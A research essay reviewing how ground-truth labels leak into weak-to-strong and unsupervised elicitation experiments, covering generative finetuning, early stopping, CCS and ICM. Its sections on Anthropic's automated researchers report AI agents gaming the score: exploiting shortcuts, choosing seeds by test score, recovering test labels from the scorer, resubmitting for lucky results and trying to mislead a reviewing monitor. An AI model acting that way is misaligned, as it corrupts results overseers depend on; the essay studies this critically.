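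The paper reports that generative finetuning improves PGR by approximately 10–20%, which must mean percentage points if the combined figure is to reach 30–40%. The strong ceiling model was also generatively finetuned, because the step helps models trained on ground-truth labels too, and omitting it would have overstated the student's PGR. The weak supervisor was not generatively finetuned.

That design raises the PGR even if the step is no more useful to the student than to the ceiling. Let $w$, $s$ and $c$ be the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling, and suppose the step adds the same amount $g$ to the last two. Then

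$$\frac{(s+g)-w}{(c+g)-w} > \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

as long as the ceiling is above both of the others. Take a supervisor at 60%, a student at 61% and a ceiling at 70%, for a PGR of 0.10. If generative finetuning adds two points to the student and two to the ceiling, the PGR becomes 3/12, or 0.25. An equal benefit of two points is enough to produce a gain of the reported size.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues report the missing condition, in which every base model, including the supervisors, got the extra step. The PGR still improved, so the arithmetic above can't be the whole explanation. But the larger models may have learned more from the same text than the small supervisor did, in which case the leak's effect on the PGR wouldn't cancel out. These experiments therefore can't determine whether the step helped the student use what it already knew or the completions taught it what good answers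 look like.

### Stopping at the best checkpoint

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes early stopping on ground truth as cheating, because it uses the true labels to choose when to stop training. Training on weak labels rewards the student for copying its supervisor's mistakes, and with unlimited data it would copy them perfectly, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. Before that point, the student is often more accurate than its supervisor. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy on the reward-modelling task rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

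Someone who can see the test labels can stop training when test performance peaks. On the ChatGPT comparisons, this raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points. On the language datasets, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student agreed best with held-out weak labels. An overseer could also stop training based on weak labels, so about a third of the benefit of early stopping was available without seeing the test labels.

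Burns and colleagues state that a stopping rule based on ground truth isn't a valid method, and use it only to show how much a better rule could gain. For their main results, they stop on weak labels for the language datasets and don't stop early for chess or reward modelling. The 30–40% figure for reward modelling was obtained with ground-truth stopping, so their only result for that task without leaked labels is the original one of about 10%. Generative finetuning alone presumably gives between 20% and 30%, and how much of that is a legitimate oversight gain depends on who wrote the completions.

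Choosing one checkpoint out of 32 takes at most five bits of label information, however many examples are in the test set. The resulting gain in accuracy has two parts. Some checkpoints would also do better on new examples, but an overseer has no way to tell which. Others only look better because the test set is finite, and Burns and colleagues note in a footnote that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason. Measuring the chosen checkpoint on fresh test data removes the second part of the gain but not the first.

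A later replication by EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, kept ground truth out of this decision. It used a small Qwen model as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, and split each dataset four ways:

- ground-truth labels to train the supervisor
- weak labels to train the student
- more weak labels to decide when to stop
- ground-truth labels for the final test

The performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive on all 21 datasets where it could be measured. It couldn't be measured on another four because every model was nearly perfect. Weak-to-strong generalization on ordinary language tasks therefore doesn't depend on using ground-truth labels to decide when to stop training. The replication doesn't bear on the reward-modelling result, since it used neither the ChatGPT data nor generative finetuning, and Llama models are pretrained on plenty of human text.

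EleutherAI also tried several ways to improve on the basic method, but none helped consistently. They concluded that an overseer needs something like a validation set, because even when a model generalizes well, somebody has to check that it did, using a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. An experimenter who cheats by looking at the labels gets this check, which a real overseer would also need but would have no obvious way to get.

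### Balanced classes and artificial supervisors

Burns and colleagues turned every language dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers, which requires the ground-truth labels. For multiple-choice questions, they kept equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. For other datasets, they randomly dropped examples when one class made up more than 55% of the data.

A balanced dataset is harmless for most methods, but the best method for NLP tasks in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the balance. It adds an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they disagree with the weak labels. The loss uses a threshold to convert predictions into definite answers, and the threshold is set so that exactly half of each batch is labeled "yes". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised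 the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Most of that improvement probably doesn't come from knowing the balance. They report that balancing had little or no effect for most model pairs and most datasets, though it had a significant effect in a few settings. They also say that with unbalanced data the threshold should come from the weak model's predictions, which would remove the leak. EleutherAI used much the same loss, with the threshold at the median of recent predictions. It did better than the plain objective on 16 of 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence of a typical benefit ($p = 0.135$ on one test and $0.079$ on another).

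An artificial supervisor can leak much more about the true labels. In one set of experiments, Burns and colleagues made weak labels by randomly flipping some ground-truth labels until the accuracy matched that of a real weak model, from about 58% to 85%. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels. Random errors have no pattern, so they average out over thousands of examples, and the student learns the rule behind the correct answers.

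Real supervisors make errors that follow a pattern, often because hard examples are hard for them in the same way, and more data does not average these errors away. At the other extreme from random noise, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into the student's prompt, which made it trivial to copy. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. They point out that random noise is a very poor analogy for human error. I would go further and count randomly corrupted correct labels as leaked labels, at least for rule-level leakage, because a confused overseer could not have produced them.

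### Human text in pretraining

Burns and colleagues treat pretraining leakage as a limitation of their whole experimental design. They think it highly likely, for instance, that their models' pretraining data contained questions much like those in SciQ, one of their science datasets. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as finetuning on many tasks, so some of the ability that a strong ceiling measures was already easy to elicit. They conjecture that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, but did not test this.

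The problem is easier to see in chess, where the pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, in the same notation as the puzzles. Some students trained by very weak supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than the same model without finetuning. PGR doesn't show this loss because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, so a student that lost ability during finetuning can still score above 0 by beating its supervisor.

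To avoid human demonstrations, Burns and colleagues ran a test on images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The students were simple classifiers on top of DINO models, which learn from images without category labels. Burns and colleagues trained the students on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on another 10,000.

| Student | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
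|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students recovered around half of the gap, so a strong model doesn't need to have seen anyone perform the task. Burns and colleagues say that this experiment is free of pretraining leakage. That is true of category labels, but Lao's argument about ImageNet applies here, since people chose and framed the photographs with the categories in mind. Burns and colleagues also trained one student for 20 passes through the data and the other for 5, and don't describe a third set of images for choosing these numbers. If they chose them by test accuracy, that would be a mild case of checkpoint selection.

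Future models will also have read human text, so one can object that none of this is a flaw in the analogy. The paper's reply is that this text will contain no examples of superhuman abilities. A model may acquire those through reinforcement learning or by finding structure in data, which may make them harder to draw out.

The reply seems right about the hardest tasks, which are the ones weak-to-strong training is meant for. The objection still partly applies to easier tasks. People have written a lot about what it means for code to be safe, and a future model could apply that idea to code nobody can read. It is not yet known whether this works, and one of the paper's side experiments is mildly discouraging. Finetuning a model on easy chess puzzles with correct answers improved its average score, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above the model did no better than without finetuning.

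### Shortcuts that survived balancing

In 2026, Anthropic ran a weak-to-strong experiment that optimized the score much harder. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The agents raised the PGR on chat preferences from the human baseline of 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

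The team had tried to remove shortcuts beforehand. For the coding task, they took programs from many language models and balanced correct and incorrect ones at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not predict whether a program was correct.

The agents still found shortcuts. On mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one agent then skipped the teacher and had the strong model always choose the most common answer. On coding, they used the grouping by source model described earlier.

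Balancing by difficulty does not remove this second shortcut. Suppose two models each write half of the programs at every level, and one model's programs are correct 70% of the time and the other's 30%. Half of the programs at every level are correct, as intended, but anyone who can tell which model wrote each program can label 70% of them correctly. Researchers can't balance a feature such as authorship unless they have thought of it.

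The frequency of an answer is a more legitimate clue, since an overseer could count answers too. But it works only if the models that produced the answers are good at the problems. If they are stronger than the student, the count brings their ability into the experiment, as completions from stronger models may have done in the ChatGPT data. Either way, the score no longer measures how well a method draws out what the student knows. The same is true of the agents that wrote tests for the programs and ran them. Running code is a good way to check it, but it bypassed both the supervisor and the student.

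Shortcuts can also move a weak-to-strong result in the other direction. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied image datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually matches the label. In Waterbirds, for example, the background matches the kind of bird in all but 5% of the original training photographs. They varied the share of exceptions separately in the labelled data that trains the weak teacher and in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

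In the theory, which covers a form of linear regression, the student always beats the teacher given enough unlabelled examples if the two shares are equal. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited examples, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Results on four datasets were consistent with this. When the teacher was trained on the lopsided data, students gained most reliably from equally lopsided unlabelled data and gained less when that data was more balanced. This is probably because such a teacher is worst on the exceptions, so it mislabels more of a balanced set.

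This makes leakage harder to infer from a PGR, because two experiments with no leak can give different results if one has more exceptions in its unlabelled data. Liu and colleagues offer a remedy that doesn't require identifying the exceptions. The student retrains on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, and this improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The standard remedy for a shortcut, balancing the data directly, would make some use of the withheld labels, because only someone who knows which bird is in a photograph can say whether the background fits.

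### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed them

To guard against methods that fit one dataset too closely, Wen and colleagues ran half of their tests on examples that differed from the training data. The mathematics questions came from a different competition, and the coding questions were harder than those in training. The shortcuts still worked on these examples, although shortcuts are usually expected to fail when the data changes.

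The second test set probably missed these shortcuts because only its questions were new, and the shortcuts came from how the answers were made. If the same models wrote the solutions to the harder problems, they kept their recognisable styles and their relative reliability, and a common answer was still more likely to be right than a rare one. Catching the shortcuts would have required answers from a different source.

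The agents could also see how they were doing on the new questions, because the PGR that the server returned covered both test sets. Submissions were unlimited as well, so Wen and colleagues describe their test set as "essentially" a validation set. An out-of-distribution test loses much of its value once someone optimizes against it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any looser limit, the agents budgeted their attempts and the same behaviour came back.

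### Seeds chosen by test score

Unlimited scoring also made it easy to select among models trained with different seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In the extreme case that Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best PGR, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the cycle.

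The first round predictably inflates the score. Suppose the test accuracies of 16 seeds vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 16 will on average be about 1.8 points above the mean. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, choosing that seed adds 0.09 to the PGR even though the method has not improved.

The leak is worse in later rounds, because the selected model supplies training labels or starting weights to its successors. Information from the test labels therefore enters the training process, even though the training data contains no test labels. Choosing one seed out of 16 conveys up to four bits, so ten rounds could pass on up to 40. How much this improves accuracy depends on whether the seeds differ in ways that persist. If they do, each generation has a better starting point than an overseer could have found, and a fresh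 test set would confirm the improvement without revealing how the agent achieved it.

Random seeds need not be a problem. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trains 16 models with different seeds and combines all their predictions after trimming the extremes. It tunes the models by checking, on unlabeled training examples, that their answers stay consistent when the two responses in a pair are swapped. The procedure doesn't require test scores, although the agents could see test scores while developing it.

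Agents also recovered some of the test labels from the scoring service itself.

### How much of the 0.97 carries over

Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task, so the 0.97 figure should not depend on any of them. But the figure still comes from a long search against one test set. The best evidence about the methods found in that search is whether they work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on the mathematics and coding tasks, where they let themselves adjust settings but not add or remove components.

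The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the student's untrained guesses, which are much worse for code.

These are good results, and lucky seeds on an old task can't easily explain 0.94 on a new one. They are weaker than they look, though, because the agents could solve mathematics and coding without using the supervisor or the student's latent knowledge, which is why the team had set those tasks aside. A method developed on chat data wouldn't have been designed to exploit those shortcuts, but it might still find them if it looks for any strong pattern in unlabelled data. The coding result, where the methods disagreed most, may be more informative.

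The last test used Anthropic's own training infrastructure, Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness in chat. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Accounts differ on which method the team tested. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, while the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. That method estimates how often the weak labels are wrong and corrects them with the strong model's own preferences. Wen and colleagues think those preferences were too faint on the production data to correct anything, and that a better way of asking the model might have helped.

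This null result could mean that the method had overfitted a test set, or that a sound method needed a clear signal from the strong model and didn't get one. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because it used only one method and one simple way of scoring. It does show that 0.97 shouldn't be treated as an estimate of what the approach would recover in practice.

### Changed safeguards in the follow-up

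In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with quite different safeguards. Newer agents were given the task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and sycophancy, and worked towards higher scores on public benchmarks. The study doesn't use weak-to-strong training and has no PGR, so it can't confirm or correct the earlier number, but several of the changes directly address the earlier problems.

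Agents now submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and a separate evaluator ran it on test examples the agents never saw. Each kind of behaviour also had a benchmark that the agents were never told about and that the operating system prevented them from accessing. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper about its method, which the system froze so that nobody could change it to fit the result. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or didn't match its description.

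The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to pick which method to test further, which they acknowledge made it a validation set. The final test used simulated conversations that had not been used for any selection. Protection against leakage was less complete for the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. The agents knew the names of those benchmarks and could search the web, so the monitor was the main safeguard against benchmark data entering training.

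A second monitor later checked the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its task, and none became a reported result.

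The new safeguards dealt with the more inventive routes to leakage but left the simplest one open, because an agent that gets a noisy score back can always try again. Even without cheating, the reported score for each behaviour is the best of roughly 150 methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards.

### What case reports can say about frequency

The 2.4% is the share of methods in one system, built by one kind of agent, that a monitor flagged and a second reading confirmed, rather than a rate of leakage. The monitor may have missed cases, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Most of the 39 cases were attempts that gained nothing, so the figure is a poor guide to how many published results are wrong.

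The other cases can't be used to estimate how often leakage occurs, because there is no count of the experiments they were drawn from. They come from two companies and are known because the researchers looked for problems and chose to describe them. Teams that look less carefully report fewer problems, which would make leakage seem rarer than it is. But nine agents with 800 hours and a score to maximize will find flaws that a human team working for a week would miss, so their results may overstate the risk in ordinary research.

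Case reports are much better for refuting a general claim than for estimating how common leakage is. One working shortcut is enough to show that balanced labels and an out-of-distribution test don't guarantee a clean result. None of the authors had predicted any of the agents' tricks. To estimate how common leakage is, somebody would have to sample published experiments without regard to their reputation and check each one in the same way.

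## Leaks reported in methods that find answers without labels

A weak-to-strong student is allowed to learn from its supervisor's noisy labels, but unsupervised elicitation has no supervisor, so any label information that reaches the method is a leak. The best-documented leaks are in contrast-consistent search (CCS), which reads a model's internal activity, and internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses the model's own predictions. In both, ground-truth labels entered through steps that looked like routine preparation.

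### How contrast-consistent search works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model represents as true, even when it writes something false. CCS uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, instead of its answers.

The researcher first turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair of one true text and one false text, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the end of each.

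These two sets of activations differ partly because only one text is true, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, CCS normalizes the "Yes" and "No" groups separately, subtracting each group's average activation from every activation in that group.

CCS then trains a probe, a very small classifier that converts activations into a probability $p$ that the text is true. For a pair $x^+$ and $x^-$, the training loss is

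$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Neither term in the formula uses labels. The first is for consistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second is for confidence, and stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 to one text and 0.1 to the other has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

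Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS got 71.2% of the questions right. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on ground-truth labels gave 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between those two. Burns, Ye and colleagues left a sixth model, T0, out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples.

### Choosing the direction and the layer

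A CCS probe that gives 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one has a loss of zero, just like the correct probe, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. Burns, Ye and colleagues reported whichever direction was more accurate on each test set, which leaks one bit of information from the labels. This leak carried over to the CCS baseline in the ICM paper.

The paper's appendix describes a way to avoid this. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group the probe puts the joined statement in is therefore the false one. The paper's experiments didn't use this method, which needs a model that handles "and" reliably.

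Labels can also leak through the choice of layer, because CCS can read any layer of a network. Burns, Ye and colleagues mostly used the last layer. When a model had two parts to choose between, they chose by training loss, which needs no labels. Later experimenters were less strict. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also reported only the best layer's result for their CCS baseline.

On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses that people have ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness, this gave CCS an accuracy of 53%. With 933 test examples, a probe that has learned nothing will usually score between 47% and 53%, so picking the best of many such probes could produce 53% by chance. The leak raises the score of CCS, the baseline, so ICM's lead over it is probably larger than reported.

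### Balanced data and the normalization step

Burns, Ye and colleagues used labels to balance the CCS datasets so that the two answers were equally common. This is the least visible use of labels in CCS, but it matters most because the normalization step depends on the balance.

Suppose that the activations contain a truth component, which is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and that the answer is "Yes" for a share $\pi$ of the questions. The "Yes" texts then have an average truth component of $2\pi - 1$ and the "No" texts $1 - 2\pi$. Normalization subtracts these averages along with the effect of the words themselves. Before normalization, the "Yes" text's truth component exceeds the "No" text's by 2 if the answer is "Yes", and by −2 if it is "No". Afterwards, these differences are

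$$4(1-\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad -4\pi$$

With balanced data they are still 2 and −2. If 90% of the answers are "Yes", they become 0.4 and −3.6, so a little noise can make the probe answer "No" when the correct answer is "Yes". Even if the probe has found exactly the right direction, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in the difference reduces its accuracy from 98% on balanced data to 69% on the 90:10 mix, where always answering "Yes" would score 90%.

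Imbalance also makes the truth direction harder to find. The variance of the difference along it is $16\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 4 for balanced data, 1.44 for a 90:10 mix and 0.16 for a 99:1 mix, where almost any other feature varies more.

The Alignment Forum post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* tested this on real data by dropping examples with one of the two answers until each dataset had the desired imbalance. The performance of CCS fell considerably once the ratio reached 20:80 on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and 10:90 on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The post reports that some datasets were surprisingly robust, but concludes that nobody should trust CCS in a fully unsupervised application without further work, since balancing a dataset requires its labels.

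This leak doesn't explain why CCS beat direct questioning, because that baseline also used the even split of labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues adjusted the models' direct answers so that half were "Yes" and half "No", which raised accuracy by about 5% on average.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) varied the share of correct solutions in training data from the GSM8K mathematics problems. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random correct example above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Compared with training on balanced data, CCS did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, and significantly worse when every solution was correct.

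The calculation above predicts failure in each case, because the truth component would be the same in every pair. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as more wrong than others, which leaves enough variation for the probe to find. AUROC is also lenient here, since it depends only on how the examples are ranked and doesn't count errors caused by a misplaced threshold.

The same tests gave much worse results on Ctrl-Z, a collection of computer command sequences that are either safe or malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements from an easier task reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, reports that performance was already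 low on balanced data because of features such as answer length. Ctrl-Z is closer to what an overseer would face, because attacks are rare in practice and nobody could balance the data without first finding them.

### What the consistency loss contributes

The case for CCS was that truth obeys logical rules that few other features obey, so a loss based on those rules should single it out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is wrong. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter Q. A probe with

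$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h$$

is perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, so its loss is zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple linear probe can express it. It does show that the loss can't be the reason CCS finds truth when it does.

Farquhar and colleagues also cite an observation by Emmons that the contrast pairs do most of the work. Once a researcher has built and normalized the pairs, standard techniques with no consistency loss are about 97–98% as accurate as CCS. The averages in the CCS paper work out slightly higher. Principal component analysis (PCA), which simply finds the direction along which the pairs differ most, scored 70.1%, and a clustering method scored 70.2%, against 71.2% for CCS. The similarity is less of a coincidence than it seems. If a probe gives the two texts in a pair the scores $a$ and $b$, then

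$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$$

This is large when both scores are extreme and have opposite signs, so a search for the greatest difference already favours confidence and consistency.

Farquhar and colleagues tested these methods on prompts with a second feature that the methods could detect instead of truth. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt containing a film review. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA had learned to detect the added word, as had many of the CCS probes, and only the random seed determined which probes did so. Similarly, when the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion and ignored the review, although Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only have been checking whether two words in the text matched.

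Another experiment changed only the wording of the instructions. On TruthfulQA, accuracy differed noticeably between three prompts that a researcher might naturally use. Someone who tries all three and reports the best has used the labels to choose the prompt, much like someone who picks a layer by its accuracy.

All this makes the preparation of the data more important, though none of it is leakage in itself. If minimizing the loss isn't enough to identify truth, something else must make truth the most prominent difference within each pair, and in the CCS experiments that was partly the researchers' choice of clean, balanced data. Attempts to make the method more robust have had limited success. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each separately. Canavan and colleagues tried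 this on some of their datasets, and it didn't change their conclusions. EleutherAI called the empirical side of its follow-up to CCS "largely unsuccessful".

### How internal coherence maximization works

ICM looks for a set of labels that make sense together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues give each possible set $D$ of labelled examples a score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

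They call the sum mutual predictability. To compute it, they hide one label at a time, show the model all the other examples with their labels, and check how much probability the model gives to the hidden label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognizes. One such pattern is giving every example the same label, which the second term is meant to rule out by penalizing contradictions. For example, response A can't be better than response B while B is also better than A. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

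Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent combinations of the labels involved and keeps the one with the best score.
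4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

ICM doesn't have CCS's problem with direction, because its labels are words whose meaning the model has already learned, such as "True" after a claim that one response is more helpful than another. Wen and colleagues also adjusted $\alpha$ according to how fast the search was going, without using labelled validation data.

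They then trained Llama models on ICM's labels, or showed them the labels in a prompt, and measured accuracy on separate test examples:

| Task | Untrained model | CCS | ICM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) |
| GSM8K | about 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (ground truth) |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human judgement per pair) |

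A fourth task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for ground-truth labels and about 60% for human judges.

### The authors' own suspicions

Wen and colleagues write that these results at first seemed "clearly too good to be true" and were suspiciously close to those from training on the real labels. They checked the results by rerunning the experiment several times on different datasets. They also copied the data without the labels into a new file and ran the algorithm on that file. One author then replicated the findings with separately written code on a different model, the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

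These are sensible checks, but few papers report any. They would detect a program that reads the label column by mistake, but not label information stored elsewhere in the data, such as an identifier that somebody computed from the labels before deleting them.

The sun-poem test, on which ICM did no better than chance, is a negative control. If the code had been training on the labels, it would have easily learned the preference for the sun. However, the test can only detect a leak that supplies answers outright, not one that amplifies what a model has already learned, because the model had learned nothing about this preference beforehand.

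Wen and colleagues also give four reasons to worry less about pretraining contamination:

- The untrained models scored close to chance.
- The true-or-false format differs from the original questions.
- Most of the experiments used Llama, which doesn't share the contamination problem reported for Qwen models.
- The data for the Claude-based assistant was not in that model's pretraining corpus.

The fourth is the strongest, but it covers only that one experiment. The first is weaker than it looks, because a low score without examples can mean that the model failed to follow the format, and it would then score low even if it had memorised the answers. There is some evidence that this happened. The prompts ended in a stray space, which usually comes before a number in Llama's training text, and removing the space improved the scores.

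### A consistency rule computed from the answers

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), who found the stray space, also found a leak. Their paper, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, examines which components of ICM matter. Fabien Roger co-wrote both this paper and the ICM paper.

According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule that Wen and colleagues used for TruthfulQA requires knowing the ground-truth labels. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their ground-truth labels match, and opposite labels if they don't. Wen and colleagues give the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", which can't be quite right because some questions have several correct answers, such as one that asks for cities that get less rainfall than Boston.

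They give the example of a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. Four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four have the same ground-truth label, which is false. (Istanbul is bigger than Saint Petersburg, lies partly in Europe and is not a capital.) Suppose a model knows that the first three are capitals but is inclined to believe the fourth:

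| Answer | Model's probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| London | 0.05 |
| Rome | 0.05 |
| Moscow | 0.10 |
| Saint Petersburg | 0.70 |

If the model labels each answer separately, it gets three out of four right. Applying the published rule doesn't help, because marking only Saint Petersburg as true is consistent. The rule in use allows just two possibilities, that all four are true or that all four are false. If the four judgements are independent, the two possibilities compare as

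$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.70 \approx 0.0002 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.30 \approx 0.24$$

The set of labels "all false" is more than a thousand times as likely, so the model also gets Saint Petersburg right without learning anything about it. Four answers have 16 possible sets of labels, and the rule cuts these to two. However many answers a question has, the rule leaves the model one yes-or-no decision.

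Shrivastava and colleagues point out a second effect. When ICM tests the all-true set, it shows the model a prompt in which four contradictory claims are all marked "True". The model may give these labels low probabilities because such a prompt is implausible, and this would further favor the correct all-false set.

The leak doesn't help every method. For comparison, Shrivastava and colleagues used the same rule in their own simpler methods, where the highest-scoring answer determines the result. In the example above, that answer is Saint Petersburg, so such a method would mark all four cities as true and get every one wrong.

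### The size of the TruthfulQA leak

Nobody appears to have measured how much this leak raised ICM's accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues say only that it can boost accuracy artificially.

A simple calculation shows that the effect on the training labels could be large. Wen and colleagues used 3,560 answers from a benchmark of 817 questions, or at least four per question on average. Knowing which of four answers belong together would raise a model's accuracy from 70% on single answers to 85%, assuming that its scores for true and false answers follow normal curves of equal width and that its errors are independent. Errors on the same question are probably related, which would make the gain smaller.

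The 90.9% is a test result, however, so the leak could have affected it only by improving the model's training labels. This is item-level leakage about the training examples, and the model may then have learned better general judgement from it. The leak could have raised the result only so far, since even perfect training labels gave only 92.0%.

The closest thing to a measurement of the leak's effect is an experiment in the ICM paper. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, results on TruthfulQA became only "moderately worse". That drop should include whatever the leak contributed, as well as any legitimate benefit of consistency. Much weaker evidence suggests that consistency matters more. On GitHub, mychiffonn's *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)* reports accuracies of 56% to 60% on 100 TruthfulQA examples without the consistency step, using a different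 model. Another person replicating the work commented under Wen and colleagues' post that consistency seemed to be a much larger factor than expected.

The leak affects only one of the four tasks. For Alpaca and the blog posts, the rule follows from the meaning of "better" or "more likely". For GSM8K, the rule compares the final numbers written in two solutions. The close match between ICM and ground-truth labels on GSM8K therefore doesn't depend on this leak.

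### How far random labels get

A model can also get a near-perfect score on a benchmark without any leak if it needs very little help to do the task. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by showing models a few examples with random labels. These examples show the format and the kind of question, but give no information about which answers are right.

Examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many examples with ground-truth labels. On Alpaca, the model scored within one percentage point of its result with correctly labelled examples when given one example with a random label. On GSM8K, it scored about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones.

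If the random-label baseline recovers 80% of a gap and a new method recovers 95%, only the last 15 points can be due to the method or to a leak in it. The other 80 came from the model, and could still partly reflect answers it memorised in pretraining, which random labels would bring out as effectively as anything else.

Two additions, bootstrapping and making the labels consistent, closed most of the remaining gap. Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions from one round as labelled examples in the next. Together, the additions recovered 83–100% of the gap without directly searching for mutual predictability. The TruthfulQA figure includes the leaky rule, but bootstrapping alone also moved the model closer to the ground-truth result there with each round. Training on consistent labels without bootstrapping almost matched ground truth on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA. This suggests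 that the leaky rule isn't enough to explain ICM's result.

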